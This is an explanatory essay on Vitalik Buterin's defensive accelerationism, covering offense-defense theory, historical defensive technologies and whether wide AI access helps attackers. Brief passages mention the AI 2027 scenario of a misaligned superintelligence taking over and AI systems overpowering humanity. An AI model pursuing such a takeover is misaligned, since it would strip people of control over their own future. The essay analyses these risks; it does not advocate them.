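# Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) and decentralized defense as an AI strategy

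## What is defensive accelerationism, and where did it come from?

Defensive accelerationism, usually written d/acc, is a program for choosing which technologies to speed up. Vitalik Buterin proposed it in November 2023. He is a co-founder of Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no single owner. D/acc favors technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, as long as they don't concentrate power in a government or a company. It covers much more than artificial intelligence, though worries about AI were a major reason for the proposal.

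D/acc is based on the idea of an offense–defense balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. Buterin wants to shift that balance toward the defender in many fields at once. He reasons that a society with good defenses has less need to ban dangerous technologies or to watch everyone who might misuse them.

### The quarrel of autumn 2023

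In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "techno-optimist manifesto", which championed markets and new technology against what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. Around the same time, an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers who believed that technology, including AI, should progress as fast as possible. Others wanted delay, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. In March it had asked AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, and part of the public argument over the firm was about whether it was moving too fast.

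Buterin (2023) responded to both camps that same month in *My techno-optimism*. He accepts most of the accelerationists' premises. Life expectancy rose so much over the past century, in rich and poor regions alike, that the world wars appear as small dips in the chart, and he concludes that even a decade of delay would do great harm. He disagrees with the accelerationists about whether progress needs deliberate direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of support from worried citizens, engineers and public funders. New technology did repair the damage that old technology had done, but people had to direct it toward that goal, and he thinks the pursuit of profit would not have done so.

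AI worries Buterin more than earlier inventions did because he regards it as a new type of mind that might overtake ours. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. He also suspects that AI would let a ruling clique of 500 people control a whole country, much as OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. Dictators have so far depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, but robot armies and automated surveillance would end that dependence.

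This second fear makes him distrust many proposed remedies for the first. He complains that too many plans for saving the world give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope the group will use it wisely. As evidence that others share this distrust, he cites nine social-media polls that asked whether people would prefer that one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or that everyone wait ten years. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Buterin admits that the samples were small. They were also self-selected, so the results are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

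The physicist Michael Nielsen responded within two days in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), describing the essay as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension. That is a fair description, and looking at each meaning of the "d" separately makes the combination easier to see.

### Four words and four areas

The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

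A defensive technology makes it easier to withstand harm, whether from an enemy or a virus. Decentralized protection works without a central operator that everyone has to trust. Buterin uses "democratic" to mean both a preference for open and accountable government and a class of tools that help large groups reach decisions. "Differential" means that some technologies should advance faster than others, which is the clearest difference between d/acc and e/acc.

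One of his examples illustrates several of these. Suppose an online forum wants one vote per person. It could collect everyone's identity papers or rely on a large company to vouch for its users. Buterin would instead have each user take the digital signature in a passport and wrap it in a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The forum learns that the voter is a unique citizen of some country, but not which citizen. The scheme still depends on a central authority, the state that issues the passport, but it sharply limits what anyone learns when the passport is used.

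Buterin sorts defensive technology into four areas, two in what he calls the world of atoms and two in the world of bits.

| Area | Typical threats | Some of his examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | War, disaster, broken supply chains | Sturdier infrastructure, satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filtering, germicidal far-ultraviolet light, open-source vaccines, early detection |
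| Cyber | Hacking, spam, theft of digital property | Security chips in phones, hardened operating systems, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Information | Falsehoods, scams, manipulation | Community Notes, prediction markets, wallets that warn of fraud |

In the physical area, Buterin rates resilient infrastructure above missile defense because he thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from disrupted supply chains rather than blast or radiation. In biology, he imagines a system that would let people make vaccines locally and give them to themselves within a month of the start of an outbreak.

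Cyber defense and information defense both concern computers, but he separates them by how hard it is for reasonable people to agree, in principle, on who the attacker is. Breaking into a digital wallet or flooding a website with junk traffic falls under cyber defense, because the attacker is clear. Disputes in which political factions accuse each other of spreading lies fall under information defense, because people disagree about who the attacker is. Scams fall somewhere in between, since people sometimes disagree about whether something was a fraud or just a bad investment.

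In practice, this distinction means that a phone's security chip can work without human judgment, whereas a tool against falsehood has to draw on the judgment of many people. Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches corrections to posts, uses bridging-based ranking, which ranks notes by approval from people who usually disagree with each other instead of by total approval.

Buterin concedes that "defense" is a strained label for part of d/acc. Pol.is, for example, finds points of agreement among divided groups. This helps well-meaning people cooperate, but doesn't necessarily defend them against anyone. He calls such tools "democracy acceleration."

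### The older idea

The idea of choosing the order in which technologies are developed is about two decades older than d/acc. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it differential technological development in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying the development of biological weapons. Buterin's 2023 list for biology looks much the same.

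In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford developed the idea into a principle for research funders and governments. They distinguished several ways one technology can lower the risk from another. It can make the risky technology itself safer, as carbon capture would for a coal-fired power station; protect against the harm without changing the technology, as a sea wall would; or provide the same benefit with less risk, as a solar farm would. Each of these helps only if it arrives in time, so their principle is largely about timing.

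Buterin tells effective altruists, whose movement had already discussed the idea, that d/acc is a rebranding of it with more weight on liberal and democratic values. This understates the change a little. Under the older principle, technologies are ranked by their effect on risk, so a vaccine that one ministry controls could score as well as a vaccine recipe that any competent laboratory can follow. Under d/acc, the recipe is clearly better, because whoever controls a defense may become a danger. Buterin also addressed d/acc to a new audience, software developers. He thought the AI safety movement had little to tell them except to stop, while e/acc supporters told them they were already heroes, and he wanted to give them something to build and sell.

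Buterin's 2023 essay dwells almost entirely on the half of Bostrom's advice about speeding up defensive technologies and largely leaves out the half about slowing dangerous ones. Critics in AI safety replied that if very capable AI might arrive within three years, nobody can finish the defenses in time without also slowing the danger. In his January 2025 follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he called this the most compelling objection he had met and granted that he had offered only vague appeals against building risky forms of superintelligence. He proposed legal liability for harms from AI and, if that proved too weak, the ability to impose a "soft pause" by cutting the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years.

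### Why free societies would need easy defense

Buterin's case for combining defense with decentralization starts from the history of mountainous regions. Mountainous terrain makes Switzerland hard to invade, and the country leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. Zomia, the name scholars give to the highlands of Southeast Asia, long sheltered peoples who lived without a state. He sees the opposite of good government on the open Eurasian steppe. He infers that loose and tolerant political orders survive where attacking is difficult. In 2025 he wrote that where defense is hard, the more likely outcome is a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest.

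A smaller episode at Gitcoin, a platform that funds projects around Ethereum, suggests how the connection might work inside a community. Gitcoin's formula let contributors signal which projects they valued, and in its fourth round, Twitter influencers whom some contributors disliked were among the highest earners. Buterin proposed that in the next round people should also be able to pay a dollar to reduce a project's share, which many participants hated. He concluded that groups without a central authority are reasonably good at rewarding and bad at punishing, which is why even democratic organizations tend to leave punishment to a board. Good defenses reduce the need for punishment. Authorities have less reason to invade privacy to catch each hacker if software resists intrusion, and less reason to go after people who spread a disease if vaccines come quickly.

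The mechanism is plausible, but a few mountain societies and one unpopular experiment with grants are weak evidence for a general law. Some of Buterin's own remarks also count against it. Castles made defense easy but served feudal lords, and his 2025 essay expressly distinguishes d/acc from that model. He also grants that a distant and weak central power can leave room for local bullies. Easy defense therefore seems to favor freedom only when ordinary people have access to it, so the argument depends on decentralization at least as much as on defense.

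### What goes wrong when one part is missing

Buterin tests the combination in his second essay by removing one element at a time.

Without its concern for defense, d/acc becomes a decentralized version of e/acc that spreads powerful tools widely and lets people use them as they like. Buterin notes that some who take this view call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". Wide distribution may keep any one faction from ruling the world, but if attacking stays easier than defending, catastrophe remains a constant risk, as does someone offering protection and then holding power permanently. This approach also offers little answer to AI systems that come to overpower humanity as a whole.

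Without decentralization, d/acc would amount to safety through central control. Buterin cites an extreme version in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads sound and video for machines to interpret. The scenario comes from a thought experiment published in 2019 by Bostrom, who also named differential technological development. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He points to the Covid pandemic, in which the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air, and says that government-funded research may have created the virus. The first point is well established, but the origin of the virus remains in dispute.

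The alternative to acceleration is holding technology back, which Buterin objects to for two reasons. Growth has done people so much good that they lose a lot when it is delayed, and restraint is unstable because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He admits that restraint sometimes works for a good while, as with nuclear non-proliferation, but claims it cannot work forever. The same essay also proposes a soft pause, which fits this view because he treats the pause as a way to give defenses time to develop, and expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop about five years later.

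### Surviving and thriving

The first essay ended with a proposal for living alongside superintelligence. People would build AI as a tool under close human direction, then connect it ever more tightly to themselves, eventually through brain–computer interfaces. By 2025 Buterin thought this proposal fit poorly with the essay's discussion of vaccines and computer security. So he added an axis to his chart of d/acc technologies, running from "survive" to "thrive", and argued that the two ends draw on much the same science. Solar panels and batteries support clean growth and also supply power when a grid fails. Cheap medical imaging could help to treat disease and to build brain–computer interfaces. Zero-knowledge proofs protect privacy, which makes people more willing to share data for research.

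Some of these links are firmer than others. He says the link between Covid research and aging depends on whether lingering viruses turn out to cause Alzheimer's disease. The new axis also makes the program harder to define, because asking whether something helps people flourish excludes fewer things than asking whether it protects them.

### How the emphasis moved, 2023 to 2026

The principles have changed little since the first essay. The opponents and the favored remedies have changed more.

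In 2024 d/acc gained an audience and some institutional support. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, interviewed Buterin at length and pointed listeners to a "def/acc" program at the startup incubator Entrepreneur First. That autumn Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, held a full day of d/acc talks. Buterin published his second d/acc essay in January 2025. It made concessions on regulation and discussed at length how to fund public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay and so are usually underfunded. In July 2025 he replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans that pursues goals humans would reject) takes over within a few years. He argued that the scenario underestimated human defenders.

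Early in 2026 Buterin turned to the kind of AI people were building. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes his February 9 post, in which he called for a positive direction instead of "undifferentiated acceleration". ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that ten days later he criticized a developer of autonomous agents for "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. In May Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away freedom. Their conversation, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, appeared on the website of Andreessen's investment firm.

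In September, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, Buterin called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", provided that the industry improves its practices. He put his hopes in formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a stated specification, and thought that AI now made it practical for entire programs. In October, Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* that Buterin was concerned advances in AI might weaken cryptography itself. This concern is compatible with his September statement but limits it, since a proof that a program is secure normally assumes that its cryptography is secure.

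In November, Buterin was arguing mainly against a closed form of AI safety. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, summarized him on November 3 as thinking that attempts to slow AI are hopeless and that, without an alternative model, AI safety would amount to the supremacy of a few. If that summary is fair, he had grown more doubtful about slowing AI since proposing the soft pause. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* gave a fuller account on December 1. It describes his criticism of "Plan C", under which safety-minded laboratories would try to get ahead of developers they trust less, press for a worldwide halt and share the gains afterward. Buterin replied that several groups could adopt the same plan and end up racing one another, each convinced that the others were the threat. He wanted defensive AI tools spread widely enough that no organization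 holds a decisive advantage, and he sympathized with laboratories that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. He also suggested physically dividing a model's parameters among several jurisdictions so that no one organization could easily control the whole model.

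## How can one tell whether a technology favors defense, and what do past cases show?

D/acc only works if people can tell whether a technology favors attack or defense before they know how anyone will use it. Buterin admits that this sorting will be imperfect. In his view, nuclear weapons favor attack, while nuclear power helps people flourish and is roughly neutral between attack and defense. He also expects some technologies to change roles over time. But he argues that the distinction is still useful, just as people find the idea of freedom useful despite disagreeing about what it covers.

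That answer is fair if hard cases are rare. Military planners have had the narrower problem of classifying only armies and weapons, and they have often gotten it badly wrong.

### Offense–defense theory

The political scientist Robert Jervis laid the foundations of this field in a 1978 article on the security dilemma. A country that arms itself out of fear alarms its neighbors, who arm in turn, and everyone can end up less safe even if nobody wanted a fight. Jervis argued that the dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking, and that it almost disappears when countries can also tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

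He split "easier" into two questions, one about money and one about timing. If a dollar of defense offsets more than a dollar of attack, arms races tend to settle down, because a country can counter a rival's buildup by spending less than the rival did. If striking first gives a large advantage, a crisis can become a war that neither side intended.

Buterin's argument about Switzerland closely resembles Jervis's view that strong defenses let small states hold off large ones. But Jervis was writing about relations between states, while Buterin's claim is about how people are governed inside them.

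The theory has a serious practical weakness, which is that even professionals with every reason to get the answer right have trouble telling which side has the advantage. Before 1914, most European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick, easy victories and expected the next war to favor attackers. Trenches and machine guns favored defenders instead, and the loss of life was enormous. The French and British learned from that war and expected another deadlock in 1939, but France fell within a year.

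Critics complain that scholars don't agree on what the offense-defense balance is. Glaser and Kaufmann responded in 1998, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of troops to beat a defender's $1 million of troops, the balance is 3 to 1.

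However, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that a single spending ratio can mislead. An attacker who can beat a $1 million defense with $3 million often can't beat a $2 million defense with $6 million. Success also comes in degrees, since a cyberattack might black out one town or ten. The paper therefore uses a function, F(A, D), for the level of success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. One can then compare the two sides by asking what ratio of spending gives the attacker a chosen level of success, or by fixing the ratio, say at one to one, and asking how well the attacker does as both budgets grow.

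Scholars also disagree about what the balance causes. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, argues that both main camps of realists misstate its effects. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* formally models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because deterrence then takes few arms. They do worst in the middle, where they need heavy arms to keep the peace and fight large wars when it fails. When attackers have a large advantage, wars are likely but shorter and less destructive. If something similar holds outside war between states, a partial improvement in defense could make matters worse for a while. That would be a problem for d/acc, which expects to shift the balance gradually.

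### Four tests for a technology

The most useful test of whether a technology favors defense is to ask who would gain if attackers and defenders both got it, in proportion to what they already spend. The test is useful because advocates of a defensive tool tend to imagine it only in the defender's hands. An air filter clearly favors defense, since it does little for someone who wants to spread a virus. A program that finds software flaws is much harder to judge, because its owner may repair the flaws or exploit them.

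The next question is who has to run the technology, and what happens if that operator fails, refuses service or becomes hostile. A household water filter does better on this test than a city waterworks, though the waterworks may save many more lives.

A separate question is how easily someone could use the technology to attack. Jervis thought immobile equipment, such as fortifications, came closest to being purely defensive, and he included Russia's choice of a railway gauge that its neighbors' trains couldn't use. But protection can also free a country to attack. Egypt's 1973 offensive against Israel depended on air defenses that covered the battlefield. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that once his country had fortified its western border, central European states would rethink their policies, because France could no longer march into Germany to help them. Buterin is wary of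 weapons for a related reason. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he said someone might enter the military field because of the war in Ukraine and find "something completely different" happening in Gaza a year later.

Finally, the effect of a technology can change as it spreads, partly because opponents adapt. The same interview mentions the Mohists of ancient China, who helped cities build better walls. The walls reduced the toll of invasion until siege methods improved enough to overcome them. Garfinkel and Dafoe worked out how the balance can also reverse when both sides have more of the same equipment, even if the attacker invents nothing new.

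### Why growth can help attackers first and defenders later

A wall along half of a country's border gives little protection because an invader can go around it, so completing the wall makes it far more than twice as useful. The Maginot Line, France's chain of forts facing Germany, did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that doubling both sides' resources would have noticeably helped the defense.

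Their model of an invasion uses the same idea. In one version, an attacker can strike at ten points along a front and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. Each point can usefully hold at most one unit of troops. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker puts a full unit at as many points as it can.

If both sides have equal armies and those armies grow, the growth helps the attacker at first and the defender afterward. With one unit of troops each, the defender has only a tenth of a unit at every point, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives 0.8 units breaking through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four, the number drops back to 0.8, and with five, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

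They see the Normandy landings as a real example. The Allies used deception to make the Germans guard many possible beaches, then concentrated on five. Germany could have held every plausible landing site if both sides had had many more troops, and the Allies might have been unable to land an army large enough to accomplish anything if both had had far fewer.

Software flaws follow a similar pattern. The dangerous ones are zero-days, which an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them don't. Hunting for flaws helps defenders once they can find nearly all of them, because they will then find most of the ones attackers know about. Some security researchers had argued that it hardly helps, since defenders rarely find the same flaws as attackers, which is a good argument if each side finds only a few.

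Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find a share a of them, and defenders independently find a share d. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula then leaves the attackers with N × a × (1 − d) zero-days, on the assumption that a flaw stops being useful as soon as a defender finds it. In practice a fix only protects people who install it, and many are slow to do so. Adding a term u for the share of users who receive each fix gives:

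Expected usable flaws per user = N × a × (1 − u × d)

Attackers know N × a flaws. For each one, the chance that defenders also found it and that a particular user has the fix is u × d. The remaining flaws still work against that user. The table is for a program with 100 flaws, where both sides find the same share of them.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Fixes reach all users | Fixes reach 80% of users | Fixes reach 50% of users |
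| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 50 |

Delivering fixes matters about as much as finding flaws. If every user gets every fix, the number of flaws an attacker can use rises from 9 to 25 and then falls back to 9 as both sides get better at searching. If fixes reach only 80 percent of users, an average of 20 flaws per user remain usable even when both sides find everything. The number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds a share 1/(2u) of all flaws, where u is the share of users that fixes reach. For u = 0.8, the peak comes at 62.5 percent. If u is one half or less, the number doesn't peak before both sides have found every flaw, so better search tools on both sides only help the attacker.

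The example leaves out factors that help each side. An attacker may need only one flaw and can choose among many targets, and programmers may add new flaws while the search goes on. But developers can search a program before they release it, so d can be larger than a. The two sides may also find the same flaws if they use similar tools. If both had found the same half in the first column, no usable flaws would have remained, instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found, in a more general analysis, that overlapping discoveries favor the defender. For these reasons, they thought the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding was ambiguous. They were more confident that it would favor defenders in the long run, provided that defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

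### When more spending never reaches the defensive stage

Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that are together sufficient to produce the pattern. Full protection at a point must stop the attack there, and the defender must be able to fully protect every point. Until the defender does so, there must be gaps worth exploiting. The attack as a whole must succeed if it gets through at any point and fail otherwise.

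Missile defense probably fails the requirement of full protection everywhere. If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, interceptors hit 80 percent of the time, and half of the surviving missiles strike the ship, then ten missiles produce one hit on average and a hundred produce ten. The attacker therefore gains when both sides grow equally. The ship can't solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure about swarms of drones, which can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, and so might cover the space around a target more completely.

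This makes it hard for anyone funding defenses to tell a program that is on its way to success from one that will never work, since both can get worse results as spending rises. They differ in whether full coverage is possible at a price someone will pay, which is often easier to investigate in advance than the offense-defense balance itself.

### Cannon and star-shaped fortresses

In 1494 France invaded Italy with disciplined troops and mobile artillery. The campaign was remarkably successful at first, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scholarly study of war in 16th century*. Medieval builders had made walls tall to keep out men with ladders, but the height made the walls easy targets for cannon. Italian engineers responded with star-shaped fortresses, which had low, thick ramparts backed by earth and pointed bastions that let defenders fire along every stretch of wall.

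Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, says siege cannon upset the balance between attack and defense in the 15th century and the bastions restored it in the 16th. The restored balance lasted into the late 18th century by the blog's account, though Ottoman armies overwhelmed such fortresses several times. The historian John Nef dated the defender's recovery to the 17th century, especially after about 1660. So even with centuries of hindsight, scholars can differ by several generations about when the advantage shifted, and someone classifying a technology while it is still spreading has much less evidence.

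Both sides in these wars had access to cannon and to fortress designs, and on balance the new walls restored much of the advantage defenders had lost. The walls could not be used to invade, though conquerors used them to hold captured land.

The record on decentralization is much worse, mainly because of the cost. Rome planned eighteen of the new works and gave up after learning that a single one would cost 44,000 ducats, close to 4 percent of the yearly income of Venice, one of the richest states in Italy. Siena spent heavily on its defenses, ran short of money for soldiers, and fell under Florentine rule. Devereaux (2021), in *Collections*, explains that these fortresses are central to a debate about the "military revolution," Europe's sudden growth in military capacity between about 1450 and 1750. In one influential account, they made sieges so long and demanding that rulers needed much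 larger armies, and therefore much larger treasuries. Historians dispute how much of the growth the fortresses explain. If the account is even partly right, an invention that favored defense also helped build powerful central states.

The Dutch revolt is a partial exception. Rebel towns, some with modern ramparts, helped a small country hold off Spain, then the strongest power in Europe. But these towns were wealthy, and defenses that only wealthy towns can afford don't spread power very far.

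### Clean water

Buterin says the clean-air projects he funds are inspired by the 19th-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up the water supply. Cities first filtered their water through sand, and in the early 20th century many began adding chlorine. Water treatment easily passes most of the tests. Nobody has an interest in helping cholera spread, and a filtration plant can't be used to attack a neighboring city. Chlorine was used as a poison gas in the First World War, but armies didn't need waterworks to make it.

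Waterworks are usually local monopolies, so they fall short of Buterin's ideal of protection without a central operator. This causes less trouble than it might because the operator learns little about its customers beyond how much water they use, and it doesn't have to decide who deserves protection. Residents still depend on its competence, since a failure at the plant can sicken a whole city.

Estimates of how much clean water reduced total mortality have fallen sharply. In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller compared 13 American cities that had introduced filtration and chlorination at different times. They estimated that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in total mortality in those cities in the early 20th century, and about three quarters of the fall in infant mortality. These figures became famous, but in 2022 Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees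 extended the data to 25 cities between 1900 and 1940 and corrected errors in the earlier figures. They found that neither treatment contributed substantially to the fall in total mortality, though filtration did reduce typhoid deaths and infant deaths.

The 2022 study is the better guide to the size of the effect because it covers more cities and uses cleaner data. Clean water still counts as a defensive technology, since it protects people from waterborne disease, but the study weakens the analogy that presents clean indoor air as a repeat of one of history's greatest medical victories. Germs evolve, but unlike human attackers, they don't study a filtration plant and look for a way around it. Even a large success against cholera is therefore weak evidence of how well a defense will hold up against people.

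### Web encryption

For most of the web's history, anyone on the same network could read much of what other people sent and received. In late 2015, encryption protected about 40 percent of the pages people loaded in the Firefox browser. By 2020 the figure was over 80 percent. That change owed a lot to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that opened to the public in December 2015 and gives websites free certificates, which prove to a browser that it has reached the right site. Browser makers also pushed websites to encrypt by labeling unencrypted pages "not secure."

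Many sites used to encrypt only the login page, which left the kind of gap that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. In 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that let anyone in a café take over other customers' accounts by copying the unencrypted data that kept them logged in. Sites closed the gap by encrypting every page.

Criminals use the same technology to encrypt their malware's traffic, and they obtain valid certificates for fake banking sites. A certificate only shows that the browser has a private connection to the site named in the address bar, and the site's owner may still be a thief. Still, the gains to users seem larger, because encryption stops someone from easily reading everybody's traffic at once, while a thief with a fake banking site has to trick victims one by one.

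The encryption runs on each person's device, but it relies on the organizations that issue certificates. This creates a weakest-link problem, in which the system is only as secure as its least protected issuer. Browsers trust a long list of issuers, and traditionally any of them could vouch for any site. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch issuer, and created false certificates for Google, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Engineers responded with public logs of certificates, where anyone can look for forgeries. Users still have to rely on issuers, but a dishonest one is now more likely to be caught.

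The adoption figures are good, but they count encrypted pages, and nobody has a comparable measure of the crime and spying that encryption prevented. The case for calling encryption a success therefore depends more on how the technology works than on data about harm.

### Spam filters

Spam filtering seems to pass most of the tests easily. If everyone has a good filter, recipients benefit and spammers lose. Spammers can still use a filter to test their messages before sending them. Censors can adapt the same methods to block political messages, but a filter does little to help anyone break into a mailbox.

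Early filters also did well on decentralization. In the early 2000s, many ran on the user's own computer and learned from the words in that person's mail. Large providers could filter better because they saw millions of mailboxes. They could recognize a new wave of junk after the first few reports and block it for everyone. They could also score each sending server by its past behavior, which put honest newcomers at a disadvantage because a server with no history looks a lot like one a spammer has just set up.

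Buterin writes that the need to protect against spam has made email "very oligopolistic in practice" and has made it hard to run one's own mail server or start a new provider. He offers no figures, and free storage and good search also drew people to large providers, so filtering can't be the whole explanation. But it does contribute, and it gives the largest companies power over everyone else. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail. The requirement was sensible, but two companies were able to impose it on much of the world because bulk senders needed to reach their users' inboxes.

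Email is still formally an open standard, and anyone may legally run a server. It became concentrated because spam filtering worked better for whoever had the most data. This is a warning for d/acc, because spam filtering would have seemed to meet its criteria in 2002. Catching such cases requires asking whether a defense works better for larger operators. Buterin would prefer to make spam expensive, for instance by requiring senders who want to stay anonymous to deposit some cryptocurrency. Nobody has shown that this would work for ordinary email.

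### Do Switzerland and Zomia prove anything?

Buterin's best-known examples of easy defense were chosen because they fit, a problem the four cases above share to a lesser degree. Switzerland is mountainous and free, but so many other places are mountainous that a few are bound to be free by chance.

Mountains, like castles, protect whoever holds them. Albania is mostly mountains, and the dictator Enver Hoxha built more than 100,000 concrete bunkers there while running one of the most closed societies in Europe. Afghanistan's terrain has frustrated several invaders without producing a liberal government. In a 2003 study of civil wars since 1945, James Fearon and David Laitin found that wars broke out more often in mountainous countries, which fits the idea that rebels are hard to dislodge there. Japan is a counterexample to the comparison with islands, which Buterin takes from the historian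 Sarah Paine's work on sea powers. The sea protected Japan as it did Britain, yet shoguns ruled Japan for centuries. Mongolia, the home of the steppe in his comparison, has held competitive elections since 1990.

Switzerland is also an imperfect example of terrain protecting freedom. Most of the population lives on the lower plateau north of the Alps. French troops occupied the country in 1798 and imposed a centralized republic that lasted about five years. The great powers recognized Swiss neutrality in 1815, which probably also helped keep the country free. Buterin acknowledges the role of "excellent political strategy," but a single case isn't enough to separate the effect of strategy from that of terrain.

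James C. Scott, whose book Buterin cites, argued that many of Zomia's people descended from those who had fled taxes, conscription and slavery in the valleys. If he's right, the hills drew people who already wanted to live without a state. Giving them somewhere to go was valuable, but it doesn't show that easier defense would make a settled society freer. Scott also said that his account stops applying after the Second World War, when roads, aircraft and modern communications let governments reach into the hills and removed most of the protection the terrain had provided.

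Jervis offered a reason to expect this kind of bias. He wrote that states on open ground tend to expand or disappear until their borders reach a natural obstacle. Free cities on the plains might therefore have existed and been conquered, leaving later writers to notice only those that survived in the mountains. That would support the part of Buterin's argument that says defense helps free societies survive, but it would leave little support for the more ambitious part, that defense makes societies free. To test that, a researcher would have to choose regions by terrain alone, before looking at their governments, and then count the tyrannies as well as the democracies.

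## Does wide access to AI help attackers more than defenders?

Even if attackers and defenders have the same AI, a thief needs only one bank customer with a weak password and a terrorist needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to protect every customer and stop every pathogen. This weakest-link problem is the main reason to expect wide access to AI to help attackers more. It is a serious problem for d/acc, which would rather hand out defenses than restrict dangerous tools. How serious depends largely on whether a successful attack spreads.

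### Ten thousand targets

Suppose attackers try to break into 10,000 small hospitals, and each attempt has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success. Each hospital is quite safe, but the chance that all of them hold out is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005 percent. At least one breach is almost certain, and the average number is ten. If better defenses cut the chance of success per attempt a hundredfold, to 0.001 percent, the chance of at least one breach falls to about 10 percent.

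With n attempts that each succeed with probability p, the formula is:

Chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, the chance of a breach depends almost entirely on n × p, so doubling the number of attempts is as bad as doubling the chance that each one works. AI could raise both. If it lets attackers try each of the better-defended hospitals ten times instead of once, the chance of a breach rises from 10 percent to 63 percent, and with a hundred tries a breach is nearly certain again. These figures overstate the danger somewhat because repeated attempts aren't independent. A system that resists an automated attack once will usually resist the same attack again.

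The hospitals aren't independent of each other either, since many run the same software. In the table, the same 0.1 percent is instead the chance that attackers find a flaw in a given program, which then lets them into every hospital that uses it.

| Software the 10,000 hospitals use | Chance of any breach | Hospitals lost per flaw | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different program at each | 99.995% | 1 | 10 |
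| 100 programs, each at 100 hospitals | 9.5% | 100 | 10 |
| One program everywhere | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

Shared software makes a breach much less likely but much larger, while the average loss stays the same. A country can cope with losing ten scattered hospitals, because others can take their patients, but not with losing every hospital at once. AI could make failures of that size more common. If most programmers rely on a few AI models to write and check their code, the same mistakes may turn up in many programs. Decentralization reduces this risk because varied systems rarely all fail together, though at least one of them nearly always fails.

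### When one success spreads

A thief who empties one bank account has to start again with the next. The total damage from harms like this depends on the average loss per target, so halving each target's risk halves the damage. With a contagious pathogen, a single release may be enough to cause widespread harm. If 10,000 people were able to release one, and each had a 0.001 percent chance of doing so in any year, the chance of a release would be about 10 percent a year and 63 percent over a decade. Self-copying malicious software falls between these cases, because it spreads without help but people can disconnect their machines and restore them from backups.

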